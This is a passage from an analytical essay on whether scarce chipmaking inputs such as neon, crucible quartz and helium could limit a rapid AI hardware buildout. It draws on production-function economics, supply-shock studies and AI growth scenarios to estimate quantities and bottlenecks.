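Growth in chipmaking would gradually remove this protection for helium. If chipmakers used five times as much helium as they do now, they would need the world's entire 2025 output and could no longer get more by outbidding other buyers, such as balloon sellers.

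## What economic models say about a small input with no ready substitute

Chipmakers kept running through the neon, quartz and helium shortages, so those shortages don't show how much output they would lose once stocks ran out and nobody had more to sell. Economists estimate such losses with models of production. When half the supply of a cheap but necessary input is lost, the estimated loss ranges from almost nothing to half of all output, depending mostly on how easily producers can get by with less.

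### Two opposite predictions

Chipmakers used 540 tonnes of neon in 2021. At South Korea's average import price, that neon was worth $32 million, or 0.006% of the roughly $550 billion of chips sold that year. Suppose half of it had been unavailable for a year and there were no stocks to draw on.

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 makes such a loss look trivial. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state it as

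$$\frac{d \log Y}{d \log A_i} = \lambda_i$$

Here *Y* is total output, *A<sub>i</sub>* is the productivity of producer *i*, and *λ<sub>i</sub>* is that producer's sales divided by GDP. In a competitive market, the price of an input reflects what one more unit would add to output. By this reasoning, the world would lose about what the missing neon would have sold for, or $16 million.

Engineers tend to think in fixed recipes, which economists call Leontief production. If every chip takes a set amount of neon, halving the neon supply halves chip output, and the industry loses about $275 billion in sales whatever the price of neon. The two predictions differ by a factor of about 17,000.

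Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, and losing half of an input is a large one. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which has sales of about 4% of US GDP. A large cut in electricity would clearly do much more harm than an equal shock to Walmart, though the theorem predicts the same harm from both. The assumption of a fixed recipe describes a single laser over a few hours reasonably well, but over a year, people across an industry find ways to use less of an input.

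### How the elasticity joins them

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% rise in an input's relative price leads producers to use about 1% less of it relative to other inputs. At zero, they use inputs in fixed proportions. At one, the input's share of total cost stays the same however scarce it becomes, and Hulten's theorem holds even for large changes.

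Take an input that makes up 0.1% of cost. Quartz is roughly in that range for bare wafers, since the sand in a crucible costs about 17 euro cents per wafer and a 300 mm wafer sells for something like 100 euros. Suppose also that the elasticity, *σ*, is the same at every level of use. If a share *g* of the normal supply remains and producers have as much of everything else as before, output relative to normal is

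$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[0.001 \times g^{-n} + 0.999\right]^{-1/n}, \qquad n = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

This is the constant-elasticity production function. The table shows what happens when supply falls by half. The price column gives the input's price relative to that of the finished product. The last column gives the most that producers could cut their use of the input per unit of output, however scarce it became.

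| Elasticity | Output lost | Input price, multiple of normal | Input's share of cost afterwards | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 2 | 0.1% | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 31 | 1.6% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 650 | 34% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 1,400 | 99.8% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The loss rises sharply as the elasticity falls from 0.2 to 0.05 because the elasticity enters the formula through an exponent. The input starts with a weight of 0.001, against 0.999 for everything else. At an elasticity of 0.2, halving the supply multiplies the input's weight by 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, to a still negligible 0.016. At 0.1, halving the supply multiplies it by 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, to about half the weight of everything else. At 0.05, the multiplier is 2<sup>19</sup>, or more than 500,000, so the scarce input alone determines output.

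The last column gives a more physical explanation. At an elasticity of 0.05, producers can never save more than 30% of the input per unit of output. Losing 20% of the supply reduces output by only 0.35%, because producers can still use less of the input per unit. Losing 30% reduces output by 3.3%. Beyond that, they can save almost no more, and output falls nearly in proportion to supply.

A surge in demand works the same way. If chipmakers double everything except one input, they have half as much of it relative to the rest. At an elasticity of 0.1, output rises by 91% instead of 100%, and at 0.05 by only 44%. If the supply of that input never grew, output could never exceed 5.6 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.2, about 2.2 times at 0.1, or 1.4 times at 0.05.

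The input's cost share matters too, unless the elasticity is exactly zero. With neon's share of 0.006%, losing half the supply at an elasticity of 0.05 would reduce output by 17% instead of 28%. At an elasticity of 0.1, output would fall by 0.3% instead of 4.5%.

### Why the elasticity rises with time

A fab that loses its gas supplier can do little about it the next day. It can change the laser settings within a few weeks and install recyclers within a few years. Economists call this growing ability to adjust the Le Chatelier principle, after a rule in chemistry.

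Cymer's temporary settings of 2015 cut neon use by about 30%, and its later software cut it by 50%. Software and recyclers together could cut it by 95%. For an input that makes up 0.1% of cost, these are the largest possible savings at elasticities of substitution of about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.3. Halving the supply would then reduce output by 28%, about 7% and less than 0.2%, respectively. These elasticities describe neon only loosely, because software does not become available gradually as the price rises.

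*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models how linked industries adjust over time. At first, firms cannot change how they produce, and one industry's failure can reduce GDP by far more than that industry's share of it. In the long run, prices and production adjust, and Hulten's theorem holds again.

An industry can also be more flexible than any of the firms in it. Suppose two groups of wafer makers each produce half the world's wafers, and each needs a fixed amount of quartz per wafer, but one group needs twice as much as the other. If the quartz supply halves and the group that needs less buys all it needs, that group keeps running normally and the other runs at a quarter of its normal rate. The industry loses 37.5% of its output instead of 50%, even though neither group has reduced the quartz it uses per wafer. A furnace operator who correctly believes the furnace cannot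 use less quartz per wafer may therefore still overestimate the industry's loss.

### Why chipmakers can pay almost any price

If an input makes up 0.1% of cost, a tenfold price rise adds only 0.9% to the total. For neon, even the fiftyfold rise of 2022 would have added costs equal to less than 0.3% of chip sales. A fab that stops production still has to pay for its machines, so it will pay almost anything for gas to keep running. But a moderate price rise gives it little reason to use less gas, so the price has to rise enormously before use falls much.

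Economists can use the price rise to estimate how much a shortage reduced output. Baqaee and Farhi show that the loss from a large shock is roughly the size of the shock multiplied by the average of the input's share of GDP before and after. Crude oil went from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, an average of 4.7%. They estimate that the shock reduced oil supply to 13% below trend, which gives a loss of 0.61% of world output. Hulten's theorem, which uses only the share before the shock, would give 0.23%.

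The same sum works for neon and chip sales. At the peak price, 540 tonnes would have cost about $1.6 billion, or 0.28% of sales, against 0.006% before. If fabs had really lost half their neon, a logarithmic change of 0.69, the loss would have been

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.006\% + 0.28\%) \times 0.69 \approx 0.1\%$$

of chip output, which nobody would have noticed. The estimate is probably too high, because fabs replaced much of the missing gas. But it depends on the price reflecting what neon was worth to the fabs, and it would miss a small fab that could not buy gas at any price.

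If neon had been the binding constraint and fabs had had no way to use less of it, they would have bid up its price until neon absorbed most of their revenue. The price would then have been thousands of times its normal level, up to a maximum of about 17,000 times. A fiftyfold rise is alarming for buyers but far smaller than that.

### What happens to customers when a supplier fails

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested how well companies replace a lost input. They compared the sales of companies that had a supplier in an area hit by a major US natural disaster with the sales of companies that did not, using data on 2,051 listed companies between 1978 and 2013. They could match suppliers with customers because American accounting rules require listed firms to name any customer that accounts for more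 than 10% of their sales.

After a disaster, the suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 4.5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 points, though these suppliers made up only about 2.5% of the customers' costs. If only cost share mattered, the customers would have lost about 0.1 points. With fixed recipes, they would have lost about as much as the suppliers, so the result is much closer to the engineers' view. The averages probably combine many suppliers that lost little with a few that stopped completely, so they do not give a reliable elasticity.

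Barrot and Sauvagnat found that the damage came mostly from specialised suppliers. Customers' sales growth fell by 5 percentage points when the supplier made differentiated goods, compared with 0.2 points when it made standardised goods. The gap was in the same direction but smaller when they measured specialisation by research spending or by patents. Customers lost $2.40 of sales for every dollar their suppliers lost.

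Laser-grade neon is closer to a standardised good, because any purifier that reaches 99.999% makes much the same gas. Crucible quartz is more specialised, because its value depends on a particular rock and a secret process. The study's findings are therefore more worrying for quartz than for neon. They may also understate the danger. When a disaster cuts one company's sales, rivals can usually serve its customers, but a long enough closure of Spruce Pine would leave wafer makers everywhere short at the same time.

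Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, helps explain why chipmakers don't simply accept a slightly worse material. In the model, output depends on the product of the success rates of all the steps, so one bad step can ruin the work done in the others. If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of wafers survive. At 99.9%, only 37% do. Even if a material makes up 0.1% of cost and a substitute is free, switching loses money if the substitute ruins one wafer in a hundred. The model is about quality, so it helps explain why chipmakers test new materials for so long, but it doesn't estimate what a shortage would cost.

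### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 struck four prefectures that produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, using a credit agency's records on roughly half of all Japanese firms. Sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, by 2.8 points at those firms' customers, and by 3.1 points at firms that sold to the disaster area.

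"Supply Chain Disruptions: Evidence from the Great East Japan Earthquake" uses a model fitted to firm-level data to estimate that the 2011 disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the cut would have been 0.21 points. Losses from a chip shortage would spread in the same way to makers of cars, servers and robots, so chip sales alone understate the potential losses.

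Carvalho and colleagues also compare estimates of how easily firms replace one material input with another:

| Study | Time allowed | Elasticity between material inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues, US plants of Japanese companies | Quarters | 0.2 to 0.62 |
| Carvalho and colleagues, Japanese firms | One year | 1.18 |
| Peter and Ruane, Indian factories | Seven years | 4.7 to 8 |

The rise fits the Le Chatelier principle, though the studies also differ in country and in how broadly they define an input. The estimates are averages over thousands of ordinary inputs, and Carvalho and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally easy to replace, so it would be a mistake to apply even the lowest figure, 0.2, to quartz. In the worked example, that figure would make the loss of half the supply almost harmless.

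A fab short of neon mostly has to replace it with equipment and engineers' time. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied a situation closer to this in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*. They looked at American plants of Japanese companies that depended on parts from Japan, and found that output fell roughly in proportion to imports. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between materials and the combination of labour and capital at about 0.03, with a confidence interval that reaches 0.67. In the worked example, elasticities in that interval imply losses from 38% of output to less than 0.1%. The best available estimates are therefore far too imprecise to predict how much output would fall if a single material ran short.

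### The German gas cut-off

In March 2022 Germany got about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned that losing it could destroy the whole economy. Moll, Schularick and other economists predicted that a cut-off would cost 1% to 3% of GDP in the first year, while studies for trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%.

Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them through the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that Germany bought gas elsewhere and used about 20% less of it, with industry use falling by 26% and household use by 17%. German GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

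With gas at 1% of spending, the constant-elasticity function gives a 20% loss of output at an elasticity of zero, but only 2.7% at 0.05. The fixed-recipe forecast was clearly wrong for Germany as a whole. Moll and colleagues were judging a forecast that two of them had helped make, and nobody can observe how Germany would have grown with Russian gas. But it is absurd to suppose that a stagnant economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, as a 12% loss would imply.

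The cut-off came five months after the debate, so Germany had time to fill its gas stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that if deliveries had stopped at the end of March, the stores would still have been about 25% full after the winter, compared with 65% in reality. Companies would also have had a reason to start saving gas sooner.

The German result offers only limited reassurance about chips. Output in industries that use a lot of gas, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20%. The rest of the economy escaped largely because companies could import gas-intensive products, such as ammonia, instead of making them. South Korea could similarly buy neon from China in 2022. But if the whole world runs short of crucible quartz, wafer makers cannot import wafers from somewhere that still has it.

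### Losing half and losing nearly all

The size of the supply cut matters as much as the elasticity. Baqaee and Farhi note that users can usually replace one firm's product more easily than a whole industry's. Ukraine supplied about half of chipmakers' neon, and other firms made the same gas. Spruce Pine supplies perhaps 90% of crucible-grade quartz, so losing it would be closer to losing the whole industry. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.2, losing half the supply reduces output by 0.4%, while losing 90% reduces it by 45%.

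Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far makers of chip crucibles could cut their use of Spruce Pine quartz. During the solar boom, crucible makers kept the best sand for the inner layer, which would cut its use by two thirds if the three layers contained equal amounts of sand. Makers of chip crucibles might not be able to do the same, because alkali metals from poorer sand in the outer layers might spoil the silicon. If they could, losing half the quartz would not reduce the number of crucibles they could make, but losing 90% would limit them to at most 30% of the usual number once stocks ran out, until other refineries or makers of synthetic silica filled the gap.

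## How much quartz and neon a rapid buildout would need

A tenfold rise in AI chip output would need far less than ten times as much quartz and neon, because AI chips take up only about 5% of the silicon that wafer makers ship. Robots would add little demand at first. Solar panels to power the data centres could need far more quartz than the chips.

### What the growth scenarios assume

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, superintelligent AI plans new industrial zones in the United States and China in 2028. Existing factories there switch to making robots, which help build better factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year "so long as it didn't start to run out of raw materials". According to a note in the scenario, it probably wouldn't run out, because human-run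 mines would supply the first robots, and AI would find new deposits and better ways to process ore before the robot economy outgrew those mines. The note mentions seabed mining but not quartz or neon.

The scenario takes its chip figures from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Quartz and neon use grows more slowly because it depends on the area of silicon, and chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year. The total area of AI chips in this forecast grows about 1.65-fold a year. Output, measured in chips the size of Nvidia's H100 (an AI processor from 2022), rises from 9 million in 2025 to 16 million in 2026 and 25 million in 2027.

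Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion". Once AI and robots do all the work, growth depends on how fast robots and factories can make more of themselves. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has tried to calculate that speed using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder has also argued, in an interview with Forethought, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

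Neon is in the air everywhere, but it has run short because there were too few purifiers. Input-output tables can't show such a problem. The US tables divide the economy into about 400 industries, so they combine neon with oxygen and other industrial gases, and Spruce Pine quartz with many cheaper minerals. Output of the whole group could double while output of one product in it hardly grew.

### The case for expecting a shortage

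Sceptics of a rapid buildout can expect a shortage of some input without knowing whether it will be quartz, neon or something else. Suppose the buildout depends on 200 specialised inputs, each with an independent 99% chance of keeping pace. All 200 would then keep pace only 13% of the time.

Cheap inputs are a particular worry because their small markets attract few new suppliers, and a missing input can limit output however little it costs. The shortages of 2022 to 2026 provide only limited reassurance, because buyers had stocks or other suppliers each time, and none of the shortages involved years of rapid growth in demand.

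The 200 chances are not really independent, because money and engineers move towards whichever input is scarce. An input that arrives six months late may delay a buildout by six months without ending it. An input can hold back growth for years only if its supply keeps falling behind demand, and that depends on how much more of it the buildout needs.

### How much silicon AI uses

Wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, or about 118 million wafers of the standard 300 mm size, according to SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's association. Growth sped up in 2026. Second-quarter shipments were 7.4% higher than a year earlier, SEMI (2026) reported, and third-quarter shipments were 13.4% higher, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Increase 13.4% Year-on-Year in Q3 2026* (2026). SEMI forecasts shipments of 14,420 million square inches for all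 of 2026, or about 132 million wafers, according to DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%* (2026).

An AI accelerator needs silicon for its processor, for the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold its data, and often for the layer that connects them. TSMC joins these parts in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers and over 90% of roughly 600,000 packaging wafers.

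Memory takes much more silicon than either. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2025) puts DRAM at 16% of all wafers, rising to nearly 21% by 2030. TrendForce estimates that HBM's share of DRAM wafers was 18% at the end of 2025 and will be 22% at the end of 2026.

The table combines these figures. For 2026, it uses Dean's forecast for processor growth and assumes that DRAM's share of wafers is 17%. It also assumes that packaging grows by 90%, the average yearly rate TSMC gave the Taipei Times (2026) for 2022 to 2027.

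| Part | Wafers in 2025 (millions) | Wafers in 2026 (millions) | Share of all silicon in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| Packaging | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| HBM | 3.4 | 4.9 | 3.7% |
| Total | 4.4 | 6.6 | 5% |

The packaging row is probably too high, because some of the connecting layers contain little silicon. The HBM row applies year-end shares to the whole year, so it is also slightly too high. A separate estimate in TrendForce (2025) puts AI's share of DRAM capacity at nearly 20% in 2026, or about 3.4% of all silicon, close to the HBM figure.

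But data centres also contain ordinary memory, storage, network chips and power components. Doubling AI's share to 10% is a rough allowance for these.

### Quartz for the chips

If AI chips take a share *w* of wafer area, chips take a share *q* of crucible quartz, and AI chip output rises *k*-fold, total demand for crucible quartz rises by

$$w \times q \times (k - 1)$$

Nobody seems to have published a value for *q*, but we can estimate it roughly from the earlier example of a 39 kg crucible that yields 1,170 wafers. At that rate, the 132 million wafers of 2026 need about 4,400 tonnes of crucibles. The consultancy CRU put solar demand at 65,000 tonnes in 2023, so *q* is about 6%. If crucible makers waste as much sand as they use, *q* is about 12%.

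The table shows how much a tenfold rise in AI chip output would add to quartz demand. The last column includes only quartz of the grade used in chip crucibles, so *q* is 1.

| AI's share of silicon | All crucible quartz, *q* = 6% | All crucible quartz, *q* = 12% | Chip-grade quartz only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 90% |

The last column matters most, because wafer makers that cannot accept solar sand gain nothing from a surplus of it. At Dean's growth rate of 1.65-fold a year, AI chip output takes 4.6 years to rise tenfold. Demand for chip-grade quartz would then grow by about 8% a year in the 5% case and 15% in the 10% case. Sibelco's quartz output, counting all grades, grew by about 14% a year from 2019 to 2023. This doesn't show that output of the best grade could grow as fast, but the required pace is not extraordinary.

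Wafer makers may hold back growth before their quartz suppliers do. SEMI forecasts that wafer shipments will rise only 18% between 2026 and 2029, while a tenfold rise in AI chips would need at least 45% more. The Japanese wafer maker SUMCO expects to run at full capacity in the last quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, but has no plans to restart work on new sites unless wafer prices rise significantly. In 2025 wafer revenue fell 1.2% while shipments rose 5.8%, so the average price fell about 7%, which gave wafer makers little reason to build.

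### Quartz for solar power

In the 5% case, chip crucibles would need about 2,000 more tonnes of quartz a year, only 3% of what solar manufacturers used in 2023. Solar manufacturers could easily spare that much, but their sand may contain too much lithium for chip crucibles.

Sibelco could instead divert ore from solar sand to chip sand. The company says it has two orebodies, two mineral processing plants and two chemical plants at Spruce Pine. Chip-grade sand needs more chemical treatment, so the chemical plants might limit how much Sibelco could make. Solar crucible makers could replace the diverted sand with Chinese sand.

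The buildout could also increase the solar industry's demand for quartz. Dean's figures imply that the AI chips made in 2026 need about 17.5 gigawatts of power. Ten times that output, at the same power per unit of area, would add 175 gigawatts of power demand every year. Meeting all of it with solar panels that average a fifth of their rated power would take 875 gigawatts of extra panels a year. CRU's figure works out at roughly 100 tonnes of quartz per gigawatt, assuming that the world made about 650 gigawatts of solar wafers in 2023. The extra panels would need about 88,000 tonnes of quartz a year, 44 times as much as the extra chips.

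Data centres will get much of their power from other sources, so this is an upper estimate. If solar supplied a quarter of the power, the panels would need about 22,000 tonnes of quartz a year. Chinese wafer makers could probably make the wafers for that many panels with existing equipment, since they cut production by more than 20 gigawatts a month during 2024. Chinese sand producers also expanded quickly during the last boom. Still, a solar industry growing this fast would be less willing to give up Spruce Pine quartz, and chipmakers would have to outbid it.

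### Neon for the lasers

Neon demand depends on how much fabs use their lasers and how much gas they recycle. If laser use rises *k*-fold, demand for fresh neon changes by a factor of

$$k \times \frac{1 - r_{\text{new}}}{1 - r_{\text{old}}}$$

where *r* is the share of neon that fabs recycle before and after. A tenfold rise in AI chips does not make *k* equal to 10, because most lasers print other chips. Suppose AI wafers pass under the lasers 1.5 times as often as the average wafer. Laser use then rises by 0.05 × 1.5 × 9, or 68%, in the 5% case, and by 135% in the 10% case.

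The table starts from the 540 tonnes of neon that chipmakers used in 2021 and assumes that they recycled none of it. The 2021 figure is still a reasonable baseline, because wafer shipments in 2026 should be the second highest ever, just below their 2022 peak. The last row shows a much larger buildout, in which all laser use rises fivefold.

| Rise in laser use | Fresh neon, no recycling (tonnes) | 50% recycled | 90% recycled |
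|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 910 | 450 | 90 |
| 2.35-fold | 1,270 | 630 | 130 |
| Fivefold | 2,700 | 1,350 | 270 |

If fabs went from recycling none of their neon to recycling 90%, their demand for fresh neon would halve even if laser use rose fivefold. But if they already recycled half, moving to 90% would only keep fresh demand level despite the same rise in laser use.

Fabs can adopt neon recycling much more easily during a gradual buildout than in a sudden crisis, because they can order recyclers together with new lasers. If the old lasers never get recyclers and the new ones recycle 50% of their neon, demand for fresh neon in the 5% case rises by 34% instead of 68%. If the new lasers recycle 90%, it rises by 7%.

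Chipmakers could also buy more neon. Without recycling, the 5% case needs about 370 extra tonnes a year, the output of eleven plants like Linde's in Texas. At Linde's price, the plants would cost about $2.7 billion, less than 2% of the $165.9 billion in chipmaking equipment sales that SEMI (2026) forecast in July for 2026. SEMI (2026) reported in December that third-quarter equipment sales were 45% higher than a year earlier.

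Over 4.6 years, neon supply would have to grow by about 12% a year. New plants added about 20% to supply around the time of the 2015 shortage, so this pace also seems manageable if someone orders the plants early.

### Chips for robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027 and ordinary engineers and managers ran the expansion, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. In AI 2027, output reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028.

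No published figure seems to exist for the chip area in a humanoid. A generous guess is a fifth of a 300 mm wafer, or about 140 square centimetres. That allows 2 square centimetres for the motor control and power chips at each of 40 joints, and another 60 for cameras, memory and the main computer. DUV machines print most of these chips. The table also assumes average use of about 4 grams of neon and 33 grams of quartz crucible per wafer.

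| Humanoids a year | Share of 2026 wafer shipments | Neon (tonnes) | Chip crucibles (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (Denain and Rivière, plausible for 2030) | 1.5% | 8 | 70 |
| 12 million (AI 2027, end of 2028) | 1.8% | 10 | 80 |
| 75 million (Denain and Rivière, trend extended to 2031) | 11% | 60 | 500 |
| 1 billion | 150% | 820 | 6,700 |

More complicated hands would raise these figures. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. At 2 square centimetres of chips per actuator, the two hands would add 200 square centimetres per robot. Even then, 12 million robots would use only about 4% of the world's wafers.

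Robot makers would run into other limits first. Denain and Rivière find that the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint, currently caps output at about 500,000 humanoids a year. The robots in AI 2027 would need 24 times as many reducers.

Robots could add more to demand for chip materials later. SEMI already lists robotics among the reasons for stronger industrial demand, but TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* notes that humanoids are largely absent from current forecasts of memory demand. Building a billion robots a year would take more silicon than the whole chip industry uses now.

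### If chip output doubled every year

The sceptics' case is much stronger if all chipmaking grows as fast as Binder's automated economy. After four annual doublings, fabs would need 16 times as much neon, or about 8,600 tonnes without recycling. The air that passes through steelmakers' oxygen plants today contains only about 5,000 tonnes. Recycling 90% would cut the need to about 860 tonnes, but that one-time saving offsets little more than three doublings. Steelmaking would presumably grow too, and its new oxygen plants could collect more neon.

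Chip crucibles would need about 70,000 tonnes of quartz after four years, slightly more than solar manufacturers used in 2023. Spruce Pine would probably have to send most of its quartz to chipmakers and refine far more of it to the highest grade. Two more doublings would raise the need to 280,000 tonnes, more than the highest estimate of US output in 2024. By then wafer makers would need synthetic silica or new deposits on a large scale. Neither quartz nor neon has a record of supply growth close to 100% a year, which yearly doubling would require.

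### Whether AI could find a way around

AI 2027 says superintelligent AI would provide that break. To replace a scarce material, someone has to discover an alternative, build plants to make it and persuade chipmakers that it works. AI could shorten some of these steps much more than others.

Engineers already know how to make synthetic silica and recycle neon, so much of the discovery work for quartz and neon is done. AI might still help by predicting which rock will refine to the highest grade, or by finding a way to keep synthetic crucibles stiff. Governments have begun paying for this kind of research. The US Commerce Department awarded the AI company SandboxAQ $500 million to develop materials for chipmaking (Stan, 2026, *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*). The company will work on replacements for PFAS chemicals, catalysts, magnets and batteries, but not on quartz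 or neon.

Construction offers more time to save. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is no constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. A gas purifier or quartz refinery is a different kind of plant, but the gap suggests that much of the usual delay comes from permits, planning and labour. AI could help with permits and planning almost at once, but it could replace scarce workers only after companies had built a lot of robots.

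Production time limits how quickly a wafer maker can qualify a new crucible. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships. Testing a crucible all the way to a working chip therefore takes about four months, plus the time to grow the crystal. Three such tests in a row take about a year.

Better analysis cannot remove the need for a large sample either. Suppose 10% of chips normally fail, and a fab wants to know whether a new material raises that to 11%. It would need about 15,000 chips made with each material to meet the usual statistical standards. AI could plan the tests better and run several at once, as Cymer did with its laser software in 2015. It could also simulate some of the tests, but chipmakers would need to trust the simulation with very expensive wafers.

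If construction fell from two years to nine months, and qualification from a year to four months, the total would fall from three years to 13 months. AI 2027 assumes that AI converts industry about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. A fivefold cut would reduce three years to about seven months. One full qualification test would take four of those months, leaving only three for construction.

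AI might help most by forecasting the need early. If chipmakers know they will need more neon in three years, they can order purifiers and recyclers now, so that the long construction time does not delay supply, although someone still has to pay for the capacity before the demand arrives.

### What did hold up AI hardware

AI chip production in 2025 was limited mostly by the supply of finished components and specialised factory capacity. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits, because AI used over 90% of both. In 2026 the most advanced logic wafers became scarce too. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved new AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time, and SemiAnalysis says TSMC was unprepared. Ordinary server memory also ran short from late 2025 as cloud companies stocked up, and TrendForce reports that suppliers raised prices significantly.

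Applying the quartz formula to packaging helps explain why packaging supply was so much tighter than quartz supply. With AI using 90% of packaging capacity, a tenfold rise in AI chips requires 810% more packaging capacity, compared with 45% more chip-grade quartz. Other customers had little packaging capacity to give up, so AI companies could not get much more by outbidding them. It is also hard to make more chips with the same amount of packaging and HBM, because both become part of the product, while a fab can reuse its neon.

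Low-expansion glass cloth is the closest comparison among materials. It stiffens the board beneath a chip so it does not warp in the heat. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki makes most of it, and buyers faced shortages from 2025 as AI packages grew larger. The cloth stays in the product, so manufacturers cannot recycle it into the next chip. There seems to be no public estimate of how many AI chips the shortage delayed.

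Even packaging, the input in shortest supply, grew quickly. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage slowed the growth of AI hardware, but that growth was still very fast. However, a large, profitable company was willing to invest billions in packaging, and small suppliers of gas or sand may not have such an investor.

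Advanced logic shows how quickly an ample supply can tighten. In April 2025 Dean thought wafer production very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028, and AI used about 12% of advanced logic wafers that year. But by 2027 AI could take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Quartz supply could tighten in the same way, but more slowly. If AI chip output rose tenfold while output of other chips stayed level, AI's share of all silicon would rise from 5% to 34%, and demand for chip-grade quartz would grow by less than half. A second tenfold rise would roughly quadruple that demand.
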